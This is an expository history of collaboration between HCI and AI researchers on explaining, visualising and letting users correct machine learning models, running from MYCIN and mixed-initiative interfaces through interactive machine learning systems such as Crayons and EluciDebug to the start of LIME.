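# How human-computer interaction and AI researchers have worked together on explaining, visualising and controlling machine learning

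## How artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction became separate fields

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) design computer systems for people and study how people use them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build programs for tasks that seem to call for intelligence, such as understanding speech or diagnosing an illness. Many AI programs learn their behaviour from data, and the people who rely on them, and sometimes even those who built them, cannot easily tell why a program produced a given result or how to change its behaviour. Researchers from both fields have worked together on this problem since about 2010.

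### What a learned model is

In machine learning, a model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a late-1990s Microsoft Research prototype that estimated whether a person reading an email would want to open the calendar and schedule a meeting. Its developers gave a learning algorithm about 1,000 example messages, called training data, of which 500 were about scheduling and 500 were not. The algorithm worked on features, which are measurable properties of the input, in this case the message's text. For each new message, the trained model produced a prediction, which was the probability that the user wanted the calendar.

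During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how features combine into a prediction. LookOut used a linear classifier, which essentially gives each feature one weight and adds up the weighted features. A person can partly interpret such a model, since a large positive weight on the word "lunch", for example, would mean that the word makes a prediction of a meeting more likely. Interpretation gets harder with thousands of overlapping features, and harder still with a neural network, which passes the input through many layers, each mixing the outputs of the layer before. A large neural network has billions of parameters. Even a complete list of them would not help a person understand the model, because a single parameter seldom stands for anything people have a word for, and its effect depends on the values of the others.

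### Different goals, and one pool of money

AI and human-computer interaction researchers mostly did not work together on explaining, visualising and controlling machine learning at first, despite their complementary knowledge of how computers and users behave. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) tried to explain why the fields were separate when both study computing and intelligent behaviour and both claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders. He gave a social history that concerns goals and budgets more than ideas.

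AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence. HCI researchers, or at least those around CHI, the main American conference in the field, tried to improve applications that were about to reach a wide public. The AI project would take a long time, and the governments that paid for most of it could wait, up to a point. CHI drew on companies that sold mass-market products and wanted results soon. AI research needed mainframes and later expensive workstations, while CHI researchers cared about machines that ordinary people could buy.

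The fields also judged work differently. Many of the first AI researchers were mathematicians and logicians, and they favoured theorem proving and board games, where the rules are exact. HCI came out of psychology, and its researchers held that designers cannot derive a complex interface from formal rules and have to test it on people, preferably early. Governments paid for usability studies of AI products such as speech systems, but human factors engineers did that work. They trained their participants and ran controlled experiments to detect small effects, whereas CHI researchers more often watched a handful of first-time users and looked for big problems.

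Funding was another factor. According to Grudin, HCI did well when AI did badly. Around 1960, after the first reasoning and translation programs proved disappointing, managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for their large computers. This gave a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, enough time on them to build Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface. A longer "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations, followed in the 1970s. The Lighthill Report of 1973 nearly ended British support for AI, and the American military's research agency closed its big speech-understanding programme in 1975. Influential HCI laboratories formed in the years that followed.

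Japan's Fifth Generation project brought money back to AI in the early 1980s. The American response included the Strategic Computing Initiative, which by 1988 was spending $400 million a year in 2009 dollars. At MCC, an AI-centred industrial consortium where Grudin worked, some HCI proposals failed because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold. When the money ran out again, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from a peak of 4,000–5,000 in 1986–88 to under 2,000 in 1991, and computer science departments began to hire HCI faculty.

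The seesaw fits some decades better than others. CHI held its first conference in 1983, and the success of the Macintosh in 1985 brought computer scientists into it, both during an AI boom. Grudin also took part in the history he described, having spent much of his career as the HCI person inside AI groups. In a longer history, *A Moving Target*, Grudin (2012) warned that writers who lived through the computing era bring "rich insights and questionable objectivity", and acknowledged that he had biases too. His low opinion of AI forecasts reflects when he was writing. In 2009 he cited speech technology's poor grasp of context as evidence of how far machines had to go, but language models have since made that example out of date.

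Grudin nonetheless expected the two fields to converge, mainly because of hardware. Storage, processing and network access had become cheap enough for machine learning to run on an ordinary PC or through a browser. CHI researchers had taken up graphical interfaces only once those interfaces sold, and learned systems were now reaching the same point, with recommender systems already in products. AI researchers with more modest ambitions wanted their software to be usable, and HCI researchers were starting to use AI techniques as everyday tools. But Grudin saw no good place for the two fields to meet. The Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI) had existed since 1993, but little of its research reached the larger AI and HCI conferences.

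He was right that the fields would converge, but his reasons were about cost and usability. They did not include the difficulty of explaining a learned model, which became the centre of the joint work. Explanation was already an old topic in AI by then.

### Programs that could answer "why"

In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. It was an expert system, whose knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules collected from specialists. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team recalled that the program's explanations grew out of a debugging command, which Edward Shortliffe had added to display the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify to a physician the question the program had just asked.

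Scott, Clancey and colleagues described the mature version of MYCIN's explanation system in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Suppose MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists the facts established so far (a Gram-negative stain, a rod shape, growth with or without oxygen) and prints the rule that needs the missing fact: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up to the larger goal of identifying the organism, while HOW moves down to show how the program arrived at one of the listed facts. Both commands read from a "history tree", a running record of every goal and the rules the program tried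 for it.

All this was possible because MYCIN's knowledge was already close to English. Scott and colleagues pointed out that printing the rule was often enough of an explanation. A classifier like LookOut's has weights instead of rules, so there is nothing comparable to print.

Even MYCIN's explanations fell short, in ways that had little to do with programming. The rules left out the medical mechanisms linking their conditions to their conclusions, so students learned less from them than the team had hoped. The team also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had been said earlier, so a program needed some information about the user to answer them well.

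Physicians said they wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 of them to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, near the bottom. The sample leaned towards physicians curious about computing, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing, and only 41 per cent of the other physicians who received the questionnaire returned it. The survey also recorded what doctors thought they would want from a system most of them had never used, and did not test whether explanations would lead them to better decisions.

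### Direct manipulation against agents

MYCIN acted only when someone consulted it, but by the 1990s the argument had moved to software that acts without being told to. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated such software twice in early 1997, at IUI and then at CHI. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

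Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts in small reversible steps and sees the effect within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed some 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity, and the user dragged sliders until only a few titles remained. Another example plotted 4,700 cases of young offenders. His group first took some odd lines of dots for a bug, but they turned out to be drug raids, in which everyone was brought in on the same day on the same charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that. He also argued that users who feel in control of a predictable system will take responsibility for what they do with it, and that talk of intelligent agents blurs who is to blame when a computer fails. The press release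 for CHI 97 (1997) added that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's interests, run in the background and take the initiative. Letizia, from her laboratory, followed the links on a web page ahead of its user to find anything they might like. Kasbah's agents negotiated over second-hand books and CDs for their owners. Maes based her case on overload, arguing that the web changes constantly and has no order anyone could map, that most of its users have no training, and that people with too much to do delegate. She said, for example, that she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job.

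Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than their debate's billing suggested. Maes said that agents complement good visual interfaces, and that users have to understand an agent and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman replied that he might have written her slide himself. He conceded that adaptive algorithms could do useful work out of sight, as they do in a car engine, provided that the part the user deals with stays predictable.

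They still disagreed about mistakes. Maes had deliberately chosen tasks in which a wrong guess, such as a dull web page, does little harm. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, perhaps just when it could help. Maes thought they disagreed largely because he studied professionals with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people using a disorderly web. That seems right, so neither set of demonstrations could refute the other. Neither debater had tested the two approaches on the same task, and Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users.

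### A rule for acting, asking or waiting

Eric Horvitz argued that interfaces could combine automated agents with direct control by the user. His 1999 paper set out twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the person and the program can each take the next step towards the person's goal. Some principles concern courtesy, such as making it easy to dismiss an offer of help. The central ones use decision theory to calculate whether the program should act, ask the person first or do nothing.

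Let p be the probability that the user wants a service, given the evidence, and let u be the value of each possible outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utilities of acting and of waiting are then:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The program should act when the expected utility of acting is higher than that of waiting. The two are equal when the probability that the user wants help is p* = C / (C + B), where C is the loss from intruding, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and B is the gain from welcome help, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The greater the loss from intruding, the surer the program has to be that help is wanted before it acts.

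Asking the user is a third option with its own utilities. An unnecessary question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than just acting. As an invented example, suppose acting has a utility of 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, waiting has utilities of 0.4 and 1, and asking has utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The program should then wait when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.75, and act when p is above 0.75. These thresholds change with circumstances. Missing wanted help is worse for a user in a hurry, and if that lowers the utility of waiting when the action is wanted from 0.4 to 0.2, the program should start asking when p reaches 0.4.

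LookOut applied the rule to email. When its confidence was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not identify the day, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user, following Horvitz's advice to do less, but do it correctly, when uncertain. It also waited before offering help, because people took longer to accept it after a long message than after a short one.

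How well the rule works depends on the numbers it is given. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. This gave users some control, but it meant putting numbers on their own annoyance. Horvitz gathered timing data from several users but reported no comparison of people working with and without the system. Even so, in slides for a spring 2026 design course, Mutlu still introduced the framework as the foundation for systems that act unprompted. Eight years after his paper, in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Horvitz (2007) identified a different core difficulty, getting the person and the machine to a shared understanding of what they are doing together.

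### Intelligibility and accountability

LookOut could show a user what it was about to do, but the expected-utility rule did not require it to show why. In 2001, Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, made that a requirement for context-aware systems, which sense things like location or conversation and act on what they infer. Their paper, *Intelligibility and Accountability*, defined an intelligible system as one that can represent to its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Accountability concerned people's conduct towards each other. A system that mediates between people, for instance by sharing one person's notes with another, should disclose who is doing what.

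Their model was the household thermostat. It cannot detect whether a room is too hot for someone just back from a jog, so it lets the person choose the temperature. It also displays the target temperature, so someone who is too hot despite a reasonable setting can deduce that the air conditioning has broken. A thermostat that hid its setting might work just as well, but nobody could diagnose a fault or control it.

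Bellotti and Edwards responded to a proposal to build context-aware software from reusable components that kept sensing and inference separate from the application. They objected that an application without access to its own inferences cannot explain them to users. From this they drew four principles: tell users what the system can do and what it has currently inferred, give feedback before and after actions, disclose identities and actions, and leave control with the user.

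On control, they reached nearly the same three-way split as Horvitz, but without the arithmetic. If there is slight doubt about what the user wants, the system should act and make correction easy. If there is significant doubt, it should ask for confirmation, and if there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices. They thought Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect infuriated people more because it was so hard to stop than because it acted.

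They were far more pessimistic than Horvitz about inference, and held that no system could reliably work out human intentions. The essay relies on examples and earlier studies and does not test its design principles. In one example, an experimental system had tracked one author's movements before she volunteered to use it. But the demand for intelligibility does not depend on this pessimism, because even when a system usually guesses right, its users need to notice when it guesses wrong.

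Later researchers took up explanation, visualisation and user control from these early meetings. Explanation needed new methods once systems no longer had rules to print. Visualisation, which Shneiderman had used to display films and case files, could also be used to show models and their errors. User control came to include changing what a model had learned. The two fields' first sustained joint work on learned models began in this area, with people who trained small classifiers by hand.

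## Users who train and correct the model, 2003 to 2015

Machine learning specialists usually build a model for people who see it only now and then. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which specialists sorted protein structures into clusters for a group of biochemists. The specialists produced a clustering and met the biochemists, who objected, for example, that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then adjusted the algorithm and held another meeting. This was so slow that the specialists eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many clusterings in one sitting.

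Interactive machine learning shortens the training cycle to seconds. The user gives a few examples and the model retrains straight away. The user then checks the new output, gives more examples to correct any mistakes, and repeats this until the result is good enough. Amershi and colleagues call the updates rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that each one arrives immediately, affects one aspect of the model and changes it only a little. This lets people who know nothing about learning algorithms find out by trial and error how their examples affect the model.

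Ware, Frank and colleagues used the title of their 2001 paper, *Interactive machine learning*, as a term for tools that let people build a classifier themselves. HCI researchers mostly took the term from Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University, who presented a program called Crayons in 2003.

### Painting a classifier

Crayons was a tool for designers of camera-based interfaces, which respond to things like a hand or the spot of a laser pointer. Such an interface needs a classifier that picks out the right pixels. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen (2003) assumed that designers could point to the hand in a picture but knew nothing about image processing. The designer loaded sample photographs, created a "crayon" for each class, such as skin and background, and painted a few strokes with each. Crayons then trained a classifier and showed how it had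 labelled every pixel by laying semi-transparent colours over the photograph. In one example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background. The designer painted skin over some of the missed parts, and the next classifier found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin. Another round of painting corrected this.

The learner was a decision tree. For each feature, the algorithm finds the threshold that splits the painted pixels into the two least mixed groups. It keeps the best of these splits, then repeats the process inside each group. Every pixel had about 175 features: its own colour values and sums of those values over squares around it. The tree leaves out features that do not help, so the designer never had to choose any.

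Fails and Olsen wanted to retrain on perhaps 100,000 painted pixels in one to three seconds. Neural networks took far too long to train, and even the standard decision tree algorithm was too slow, so they tested only thresholds in the middle fifth of each feature's values. This made the learner worse, but they accepted that because designers could see and correct its mistakes immediately. They argued that most machine learning researchers assumed a few carefully chosen features, scarce data and days to spare for training, and that these assumptions were wrong for this setting.

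After brief instruction, five people used Crayons on four problems until the classifier agreed with a hand-labelled standard on 98 per cent of pixels. Skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average, paper cards 2:30, a toy-sized robot car 1:02 and a laser spot 0:39. People who checked the result after painting a little finished sooner than those who painted a lot first. Fails and Olsen estimated from their own earlier projects that the gain over hand programming was at least a thousandfold. But the classifiers were tested on their training images, so the results do not show how well they would work on new ones. The laser result is especially weak evidence because the spot is so small that a classifier labelling every pixel as background would probably have passed.

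In the lecture *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Amershi (2016) described Crayons as trading accuracy and flexibility for speed and simplicity. That suits novices who can judge their data at a glance, but it is less suitable for experts and for anyone whose data needs custom features or labels from an outside source.

### Who chooses the examples

Crayons users had to decide for themselves which pixels to paint and when to stop. A later Brigham Young thesis, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, treated this as a gap and tested seven ways of guiding users with active learning. In active learning, the algorithm picks an unlabelled example for a person to label, often the one with the least certain prediction. This can reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, because people don't have to label easy cases.

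In *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, a workshop proposal for that year's CHI, Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) distinguish interactive machine learning from active learning, which they describe as an algorithmic process that includes a human. In interactive machine learning, they write, the computer is part of the human's design process, and the user chooses or creates the examples, or at least shares control over them.

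Maya Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot by example, and compared a robot that asked its own questions with one that let the teacher choose the examples. The questioning robot learned faster, but people found the constant questions annoying and lost track of how it was learning. Some said they had begun to "turn their brain off". The group then tried one robot that asked only when certain conditions held and another that asked only when the teacher said "do you have any questions?" Both learned as fast as the robot that always asked, and people liked them better. Of the two, they preferred the one that let them decide when it could ask.

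CueFlik, an image search system, combined both approaches. Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) noted that keywords are a poor guide to what a picture looks like. Someone looking for scenery who searched for "mountain" would also get a film poster and a dog. CueFlik users dragged in some images that a new rule should match and some that it should reject. The program reordered the results to fit, and users could keep the rule for later searches.

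The learner was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new image with the examples. If d(match) is the distance from an image to the nearest example the user accepted, and d(reject) the distance to the nearest one the user rejected, its score is:

score = 1 − d(match) / (d(match) + d(reject))

An image at distance 1 from an accepted example and 3 from a rejected one scores 0.75. Deciding how to measure distance is the hard part, because the user might care about colour, shape or texture. CueFlik used a weighted sum of several measures of visual difference and learned the weights from the examples. It favoured weights that brought images with the same label together and pushed images with different labels apart. If the accepted images were all mostly yellow and had nothing else in common, and the rejected ones were not yellow, hue got nearly all the weight.

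Twelve people tried six versions of the interface. The researchers gave them a sheet of target images, such as product photographs from a search for "stereo", and measured how far the participants' rules moved the targets up the ranking. Some versions displayed the whole ranking and others only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. People made better rules, from fewer examples and in less time, when they saw only the best and worst matches. Showing them images chosen by an active learning algorithm made no significant difference to the quality of the rules.

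Fogarty and colleagues suggested that people who can see the whole ranking notice small errors in its uncertain middle and keep correcting them. Those images are hard to place, and as they accumulate, the algorithm may start to weight features unrelated to the concept. This would be a problem for active learning, which often asks people to label the examples the model is least certain about. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and with twelve participants the difference in quality was only just significant. But it does suggest that users can give a model too many examples, and that interfaces should help them stop.

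The study also found that people misunderstood how CueFlik worked. Asked to invent their own rules, they chose concepts like "sports action shots" and "underwater images with fish in them", although CueFlik measured only colour, edges, shape and texture. Many of these rules worked anyway, since action shots in a search for "football" tend to look alike. But when people refined a good rule with images that had the right meaning and a different look, the ranking changed in ways they could not predict, because they did not know what the program measured.

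In a follow-up, the CueFlik team added undo and a visual history of past models. People with these features built better models in the same time, and one participant who had to work without them said it felt like typing without a backspace key.

### Gestures and friend lists

Rebecca Fiebrink's Wekinator let musicians build instruments they could play by moving. *The Machine Learning Algorithm as Creative Musical Tool* (Fiebrink and Caramiaux, 2016) describes a musician who records several images of her hand in one position, labelled A sharp, and several in another, labelled F. A classifier trained on these images will play one note or the other. A model with continuous outputs can instead glide between the notes as her hand moves. Wekinator used a neural network for this, which learned from pairs of gestures and sounds and filled in the positions between them. Fails and Olsen had ruled out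 such networks as too slow, but a musician records far fewer training examples than a designer creates by painting pixels.

Fiebrink's group learned mostly by watching people use the system. Students on a course in music and computer science began to notice noise in their own examples and give clearer ones, and some changed their goals to suit what the model could learn. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

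These models had no correct answer to be scored against. Gillies and colleagues pointed out that users judged a model by playing it, and cared about things like where one gesture turned into another and which mistakes would bother them. A standard accuracy figure can leave all this out. Users also deliberately placed examples close to the boundary they wanted. This works well, but it breaks a common assumption in learning theory that examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

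*ReGroup* (Amershi, Fogarty and Weld, 2012) applied the idea to social networks. A user who wanted to share something with certain friends started adding them to a group. After each addition, ReGroup updated a probabilistic model of who belonged, then suggested more people and characteristics for filtering the rest. In an evaluation against searching by name and picking from an alphabetical list, ReGroup helped with large and varied groups, but the older methods were better for small groups whose members the user could easily name. This is roughly what one would expect, since teaching a model takes effort and is only worthwhile when doing the job by hand would take more.

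### How people teach

The main conclusion of *Power to the People* is that designers of learning algorithms have to study the people who teach those algorithms. An algorithm typically treats its teacher as an oracle that returns a correct label on request and wants nothing else. The article collects cases in which people behaved differently.

Several studies concern reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people who give the rewards give more positive ones than negative ones. Brad Knox and Peter Stone confirmed this and found that it can prevent the agent from learning the task. If reaching the goal ends the task, the agent stops receiving rewards, so an agent that maximises its total future reward can do best by never reaching the goal. Having the agent maximise only immediate reward avoids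 the problem. Knox and Stone later designed an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward, and agents trained this way performed better in unfamiliar situations.

Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated agent to bake a cake. They told people that rewards were for what the agent had just done, but people rewarded objects it had not yet touched, such as an empty bowl within its reach, to tell it what to pick up next. When the researchers changed the agent to treat such rewards as advice, it learned significantly better.

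People also gave feedback that labels could not express. In 2007, Simone Stumpf, Margaret Burnett and others asked people to correct a program that sorted email. The researchers used paper mock-ups so that the system would look unfinished and people would feel free to criticise it. They collected about 500 pieces of feedback, in which people proposed new features, said that some words should count for more or less, and corrected the way the program extracted information from the text.

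Other researchers built interfaces for this kind of input. ManiMatrix showed a table of the classes a model confused with one another, and novices could click to reduce one kind of error by accepting more of others. Users of the film site MovieLens could respond to a suggestion with "like this, but less violent". In a study of that feature, 89 per cent of participants liked it and 79 per cent wanted it to stay.

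*Power to the People* is a selection of cases, not a systematic survey, and it includes studies by each of its four authors, so it cannot show how often richer control helps. Its authors said that more control and more information do not automatically make a better system, and one of their cases shows this. Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey varied what people saw when they labelled data. Labels were most accurate when people saw some context and the model's guess, but not how uncertain the guess was.

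### From asking why to correcting the answer

Users can only tell a model to give a word less weight if they know the model uses that word. In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards had called for context-aware systems to show users what information they have, but had not tested whether this helps. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey ran experiments on such systems and found that "why" and "why not" explanations helped people understand them. A "why" explanation gives the reasons for what the system did, and a "why not" explanation gives the reasons it did not do something else the user might have expected. Lim and Dey also listed types of explanation based on the questions people ask. Besides "why", the list includes what the system uses as input, how its model works, how certain its output is and what it would do if something changed.

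Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* that nobody had tested whether users who understood a system better because of its explanations could also make it behave more as they wanted.

Burnett's group at Oregon State University worked towards this for several years with Stumpf, who had moved to City University London. The 2007 mock-ups already explained each prediction by rules, keywords or similar messages. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, then proposed treating what a model has learned as a program that the user has to debug. MYCIN's explanations had also started as a debugging tool, but for the programmers who had written its rules. In the 2010 proposal, the model had learned its own rules, and the user debugging them might never have programmed.

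In *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) let people ask why the classifier had put a message in one category and not another, and answered with a bar chart that they could change. If the chart linked the word "job" more strongly with news than with résumés, the user could drag the bars to reverse this. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but every participant had difficulties. They had to choose among thousands of words, and changing one altered predictions for messages that seemed unrelated to it.

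The group's 2012 study used a music recommender that people could steer by rating songs or asking for certain qualities. An instructor gave participants a 15-minute tutorial on how the recommender worked and what each control would do, and they grasped the details better than the researchers expected. Those who learned more about the system while using it were more satisfied with its choices, and those with more accurate mental models of how it behaved were better at getting it to do what they wanted. These are correlations, so keener participants may simply have done better on every measure. The tutorial also depended on an instructor, which no product could provide for every user.

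In 2013 the group asked how much an explanation should contain. They distinguished soundness (how truthful each part is) from completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers). Soundness is close to what later researchers call faithfulness. People formed the best mental models from the most complete explanations and distrusted the least sound ones.

### EluciDebug

EluciDebug, the prototype in the 2015 paper, implemented these ideas. It looked like an email program with two folders, hockey and baseball, and predicted which folder each new message belonged in. The paper sets out principles for explanation and correction. Explanations should be sound and complete but not overwhelming. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them. The system should always act on corrections and show what changed, even if the change is small.

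These principles restrict the choice of model. An explanation that presents a neural network as a decision tree describes a different model, and one that covers only the ten most important of a model's 10,000 features leaves out much of what the model uses. Kulesza and colleagues therefore chose a simple model, a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, and started it with only ten words.

Naive Bayes works by counting. For each word, it estimates how probable the word is in messages about each topic, and the ratio of these two probabilities is the word's likelihood ratio. It then multiplies the ratios as if the words were independent, which they are not (hence "naive"), and also multiplies by the ratio of the folder sizes:

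odds of hockey = (size of hockey folder / size of baseball folder) × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and a message contains two words the classifier knows, "stanley" and "tiger". In this invented example, "stanley" is three times as likely to appear in a hockey message as in a baseball one, and "tiger" is half as likely. The odds of hockey are then 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. A user who sees these two contributions may decide that "tiger" should not affect the prediction and set it to neutral, which changes its ratio to 1. The odds become 3, and the probability rises to 3 / 4 = 0.75. This edit directly corrects one reason for the prediction, whereas if the user had only labelled the message as hockey, the algorithm would have determined what to learn from the label.

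Each message appeared with a cloud of its words. A word's size showed how strongly it pointed to a topic, and its colour showed which topic. A bar chart below showed the folder sizes. Another panel listed every word in the model, with bars that users could drag up or down, and let them add or delete words. Arrows marked each rise or fall in confidence, and a grey background marked messages whose prediction had just changed.

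To let users drag the bars, the designers used a detail of how naive Bayes estimates probabilities:

P(word | topic) = (added count + real count) / (total of added counts + total of real counts)

The added count is normally 1 for every word, so that a word the classifier has never seen in a topic does not get a probability of zero. Dragging a word's bar up raises the added count, as if the word had appeared in more messages on that topic. A fixed added count would matter less as the user labelled more messages and the real counts grew, so EluciDebug rescaled it after each new label to preserve the proportion the user had set.

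The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full prototype. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Afterwards they took a test on how this kind of classifier makes its decisions.

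People with explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on the test, 52 per cent higher than the control group's 10.4. About three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to a topic, where the explanation group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8. Most people in both groups failed to grasp that folder size mattered. The explanation group also had a word chart in the test like the one in the prototype, so some of the gap may reflect what they could read off the page rather than what they had learned during the half-hour.

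Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and seldom includes others. They calculated it twice, once using the word list the participants had worked with and once using every word in the messages the participants had labelled.

| | With explanations | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 37 |
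| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1, words in the user's model | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1, all words in labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The group given explanations did better on the first measure. Its members added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and adjusted others 18.3 times, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as an action in the control group. But the control group had no way to add words, so its classifiers never had more than ten. When that limit was removed, plain labelling scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, but it used nearly four times as many labels. After equal numbers of actions, the control group was never ahead.

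So explanatory debugging is best when labels are scarce, for instance when someone has just created a folder and has few messages to put in it. If labelling is quick and there is plenty to label, labelling alone may work better. The explanations may even have distracted people from useful labelling, since three of those who had them labelled nothing. People still preferred the full version, rating its helpfulness at 4.8 out of 6 against 4.3, and they did not report that it was more work.

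### Where teaching by hand breaks down

All these systems depend on a teacher with a clear and stable idea of what they want. Gillies and colleagues observed that people often work out what a concept is while they are teaching it. A musician may add or drop gestures, and someone sorting email may decide halfway through that a message about a player's contract is not really about sport. EluciDebug gave old labels the same weight as new ones, so if the user's idea of a concept changed, the early examples would continue to conflict with the later ones.

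Machine learning researchers have usually dealt with bad labels by designing algorithms that tolerate them, while HCI researchers have usually designed interfaces that help people produce fewer of them. Amershi's lecture gives structured labelling, from 2014, as an example of such an interface. It lets people sort items into tagged groups before settling on a label, and merge or split the groups when they change their minds.

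A correction can also make other predictions worse. When the user in the example above set "tiger" to neutral, one hockey message's probability of being about hockey rose from 0.60 to 0.75. But for a baseball message whose only known word is "tiger", the probability of being about baseball fell from 2/3 to 1/2, so the classifier no longer favours the correct topic. The explanation of the first message doesn't show the user this effect on the second. EluciDebug's undo button and grey backgrounds help if the user notices the change, but nobody rereads more than a thousand messages after each edit. The rule that the system should always honour feedback makes this problem worse when the feedback is mistaken.

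Keeping the word list short enough to read also lowered accuracy a good deal. With the control group's messages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 using ten words and 0.94 using all of them. But with all the words, users would have had the same problem as the participants in 2011, who had thousands to choose from. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether explanatory debugging could work with other kinds of model.

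The loop fails for large neural networks because retraining after every correction takes far too long and there is no list of words with bars to drag. Researchers only began to give users something like those bars for language models in about 2023, by letting them adjust the model's internal state while it runs.

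## Explanation algorithms and the first shared research agendas, 2016 to 2018

By 2015, deep neural networks were making the fastest progress on images and language, but users could not correct them by hand as they had corrected EluciDebug's word list. Researchers had long criticised neural networks as impossible to interpret. According to *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018), the successes of deep learning revived that criticism and drew many more people to work on explanation.

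Machine learning researchers, who had access to the networks, developed most of the new methods. These methods calculated how much each part of a single input contributed to a trained model's output. This is called post-hoc explanation because it is done after training, and it leaves the model unchanged. Users could view the explanations but usually could not use them to change the model.

The topic grew quickly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years. The American military's research agency, DARPA, had started a programme on explainable AI (XAI), and many researchers read a new European data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

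### Fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works with any classifier, because it only runs the model and never looks inside. To explain a prediction about a piece of text, LIME does the following:

1. It lists the words in the text and treats each one as present or absent. For an image, it uses patches of similar pixels and greys out the absent ones.
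2. It makes thousands of altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that uses only a few words to the weighted results, and shows those words with their weights.

The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost linearly near one input. Formally, LIME looks for

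explanation = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and the sum runs over the altered copies z. L measures how poorly g approximates f near the input. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω penalises the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, so an explanation cannot have more than K words.

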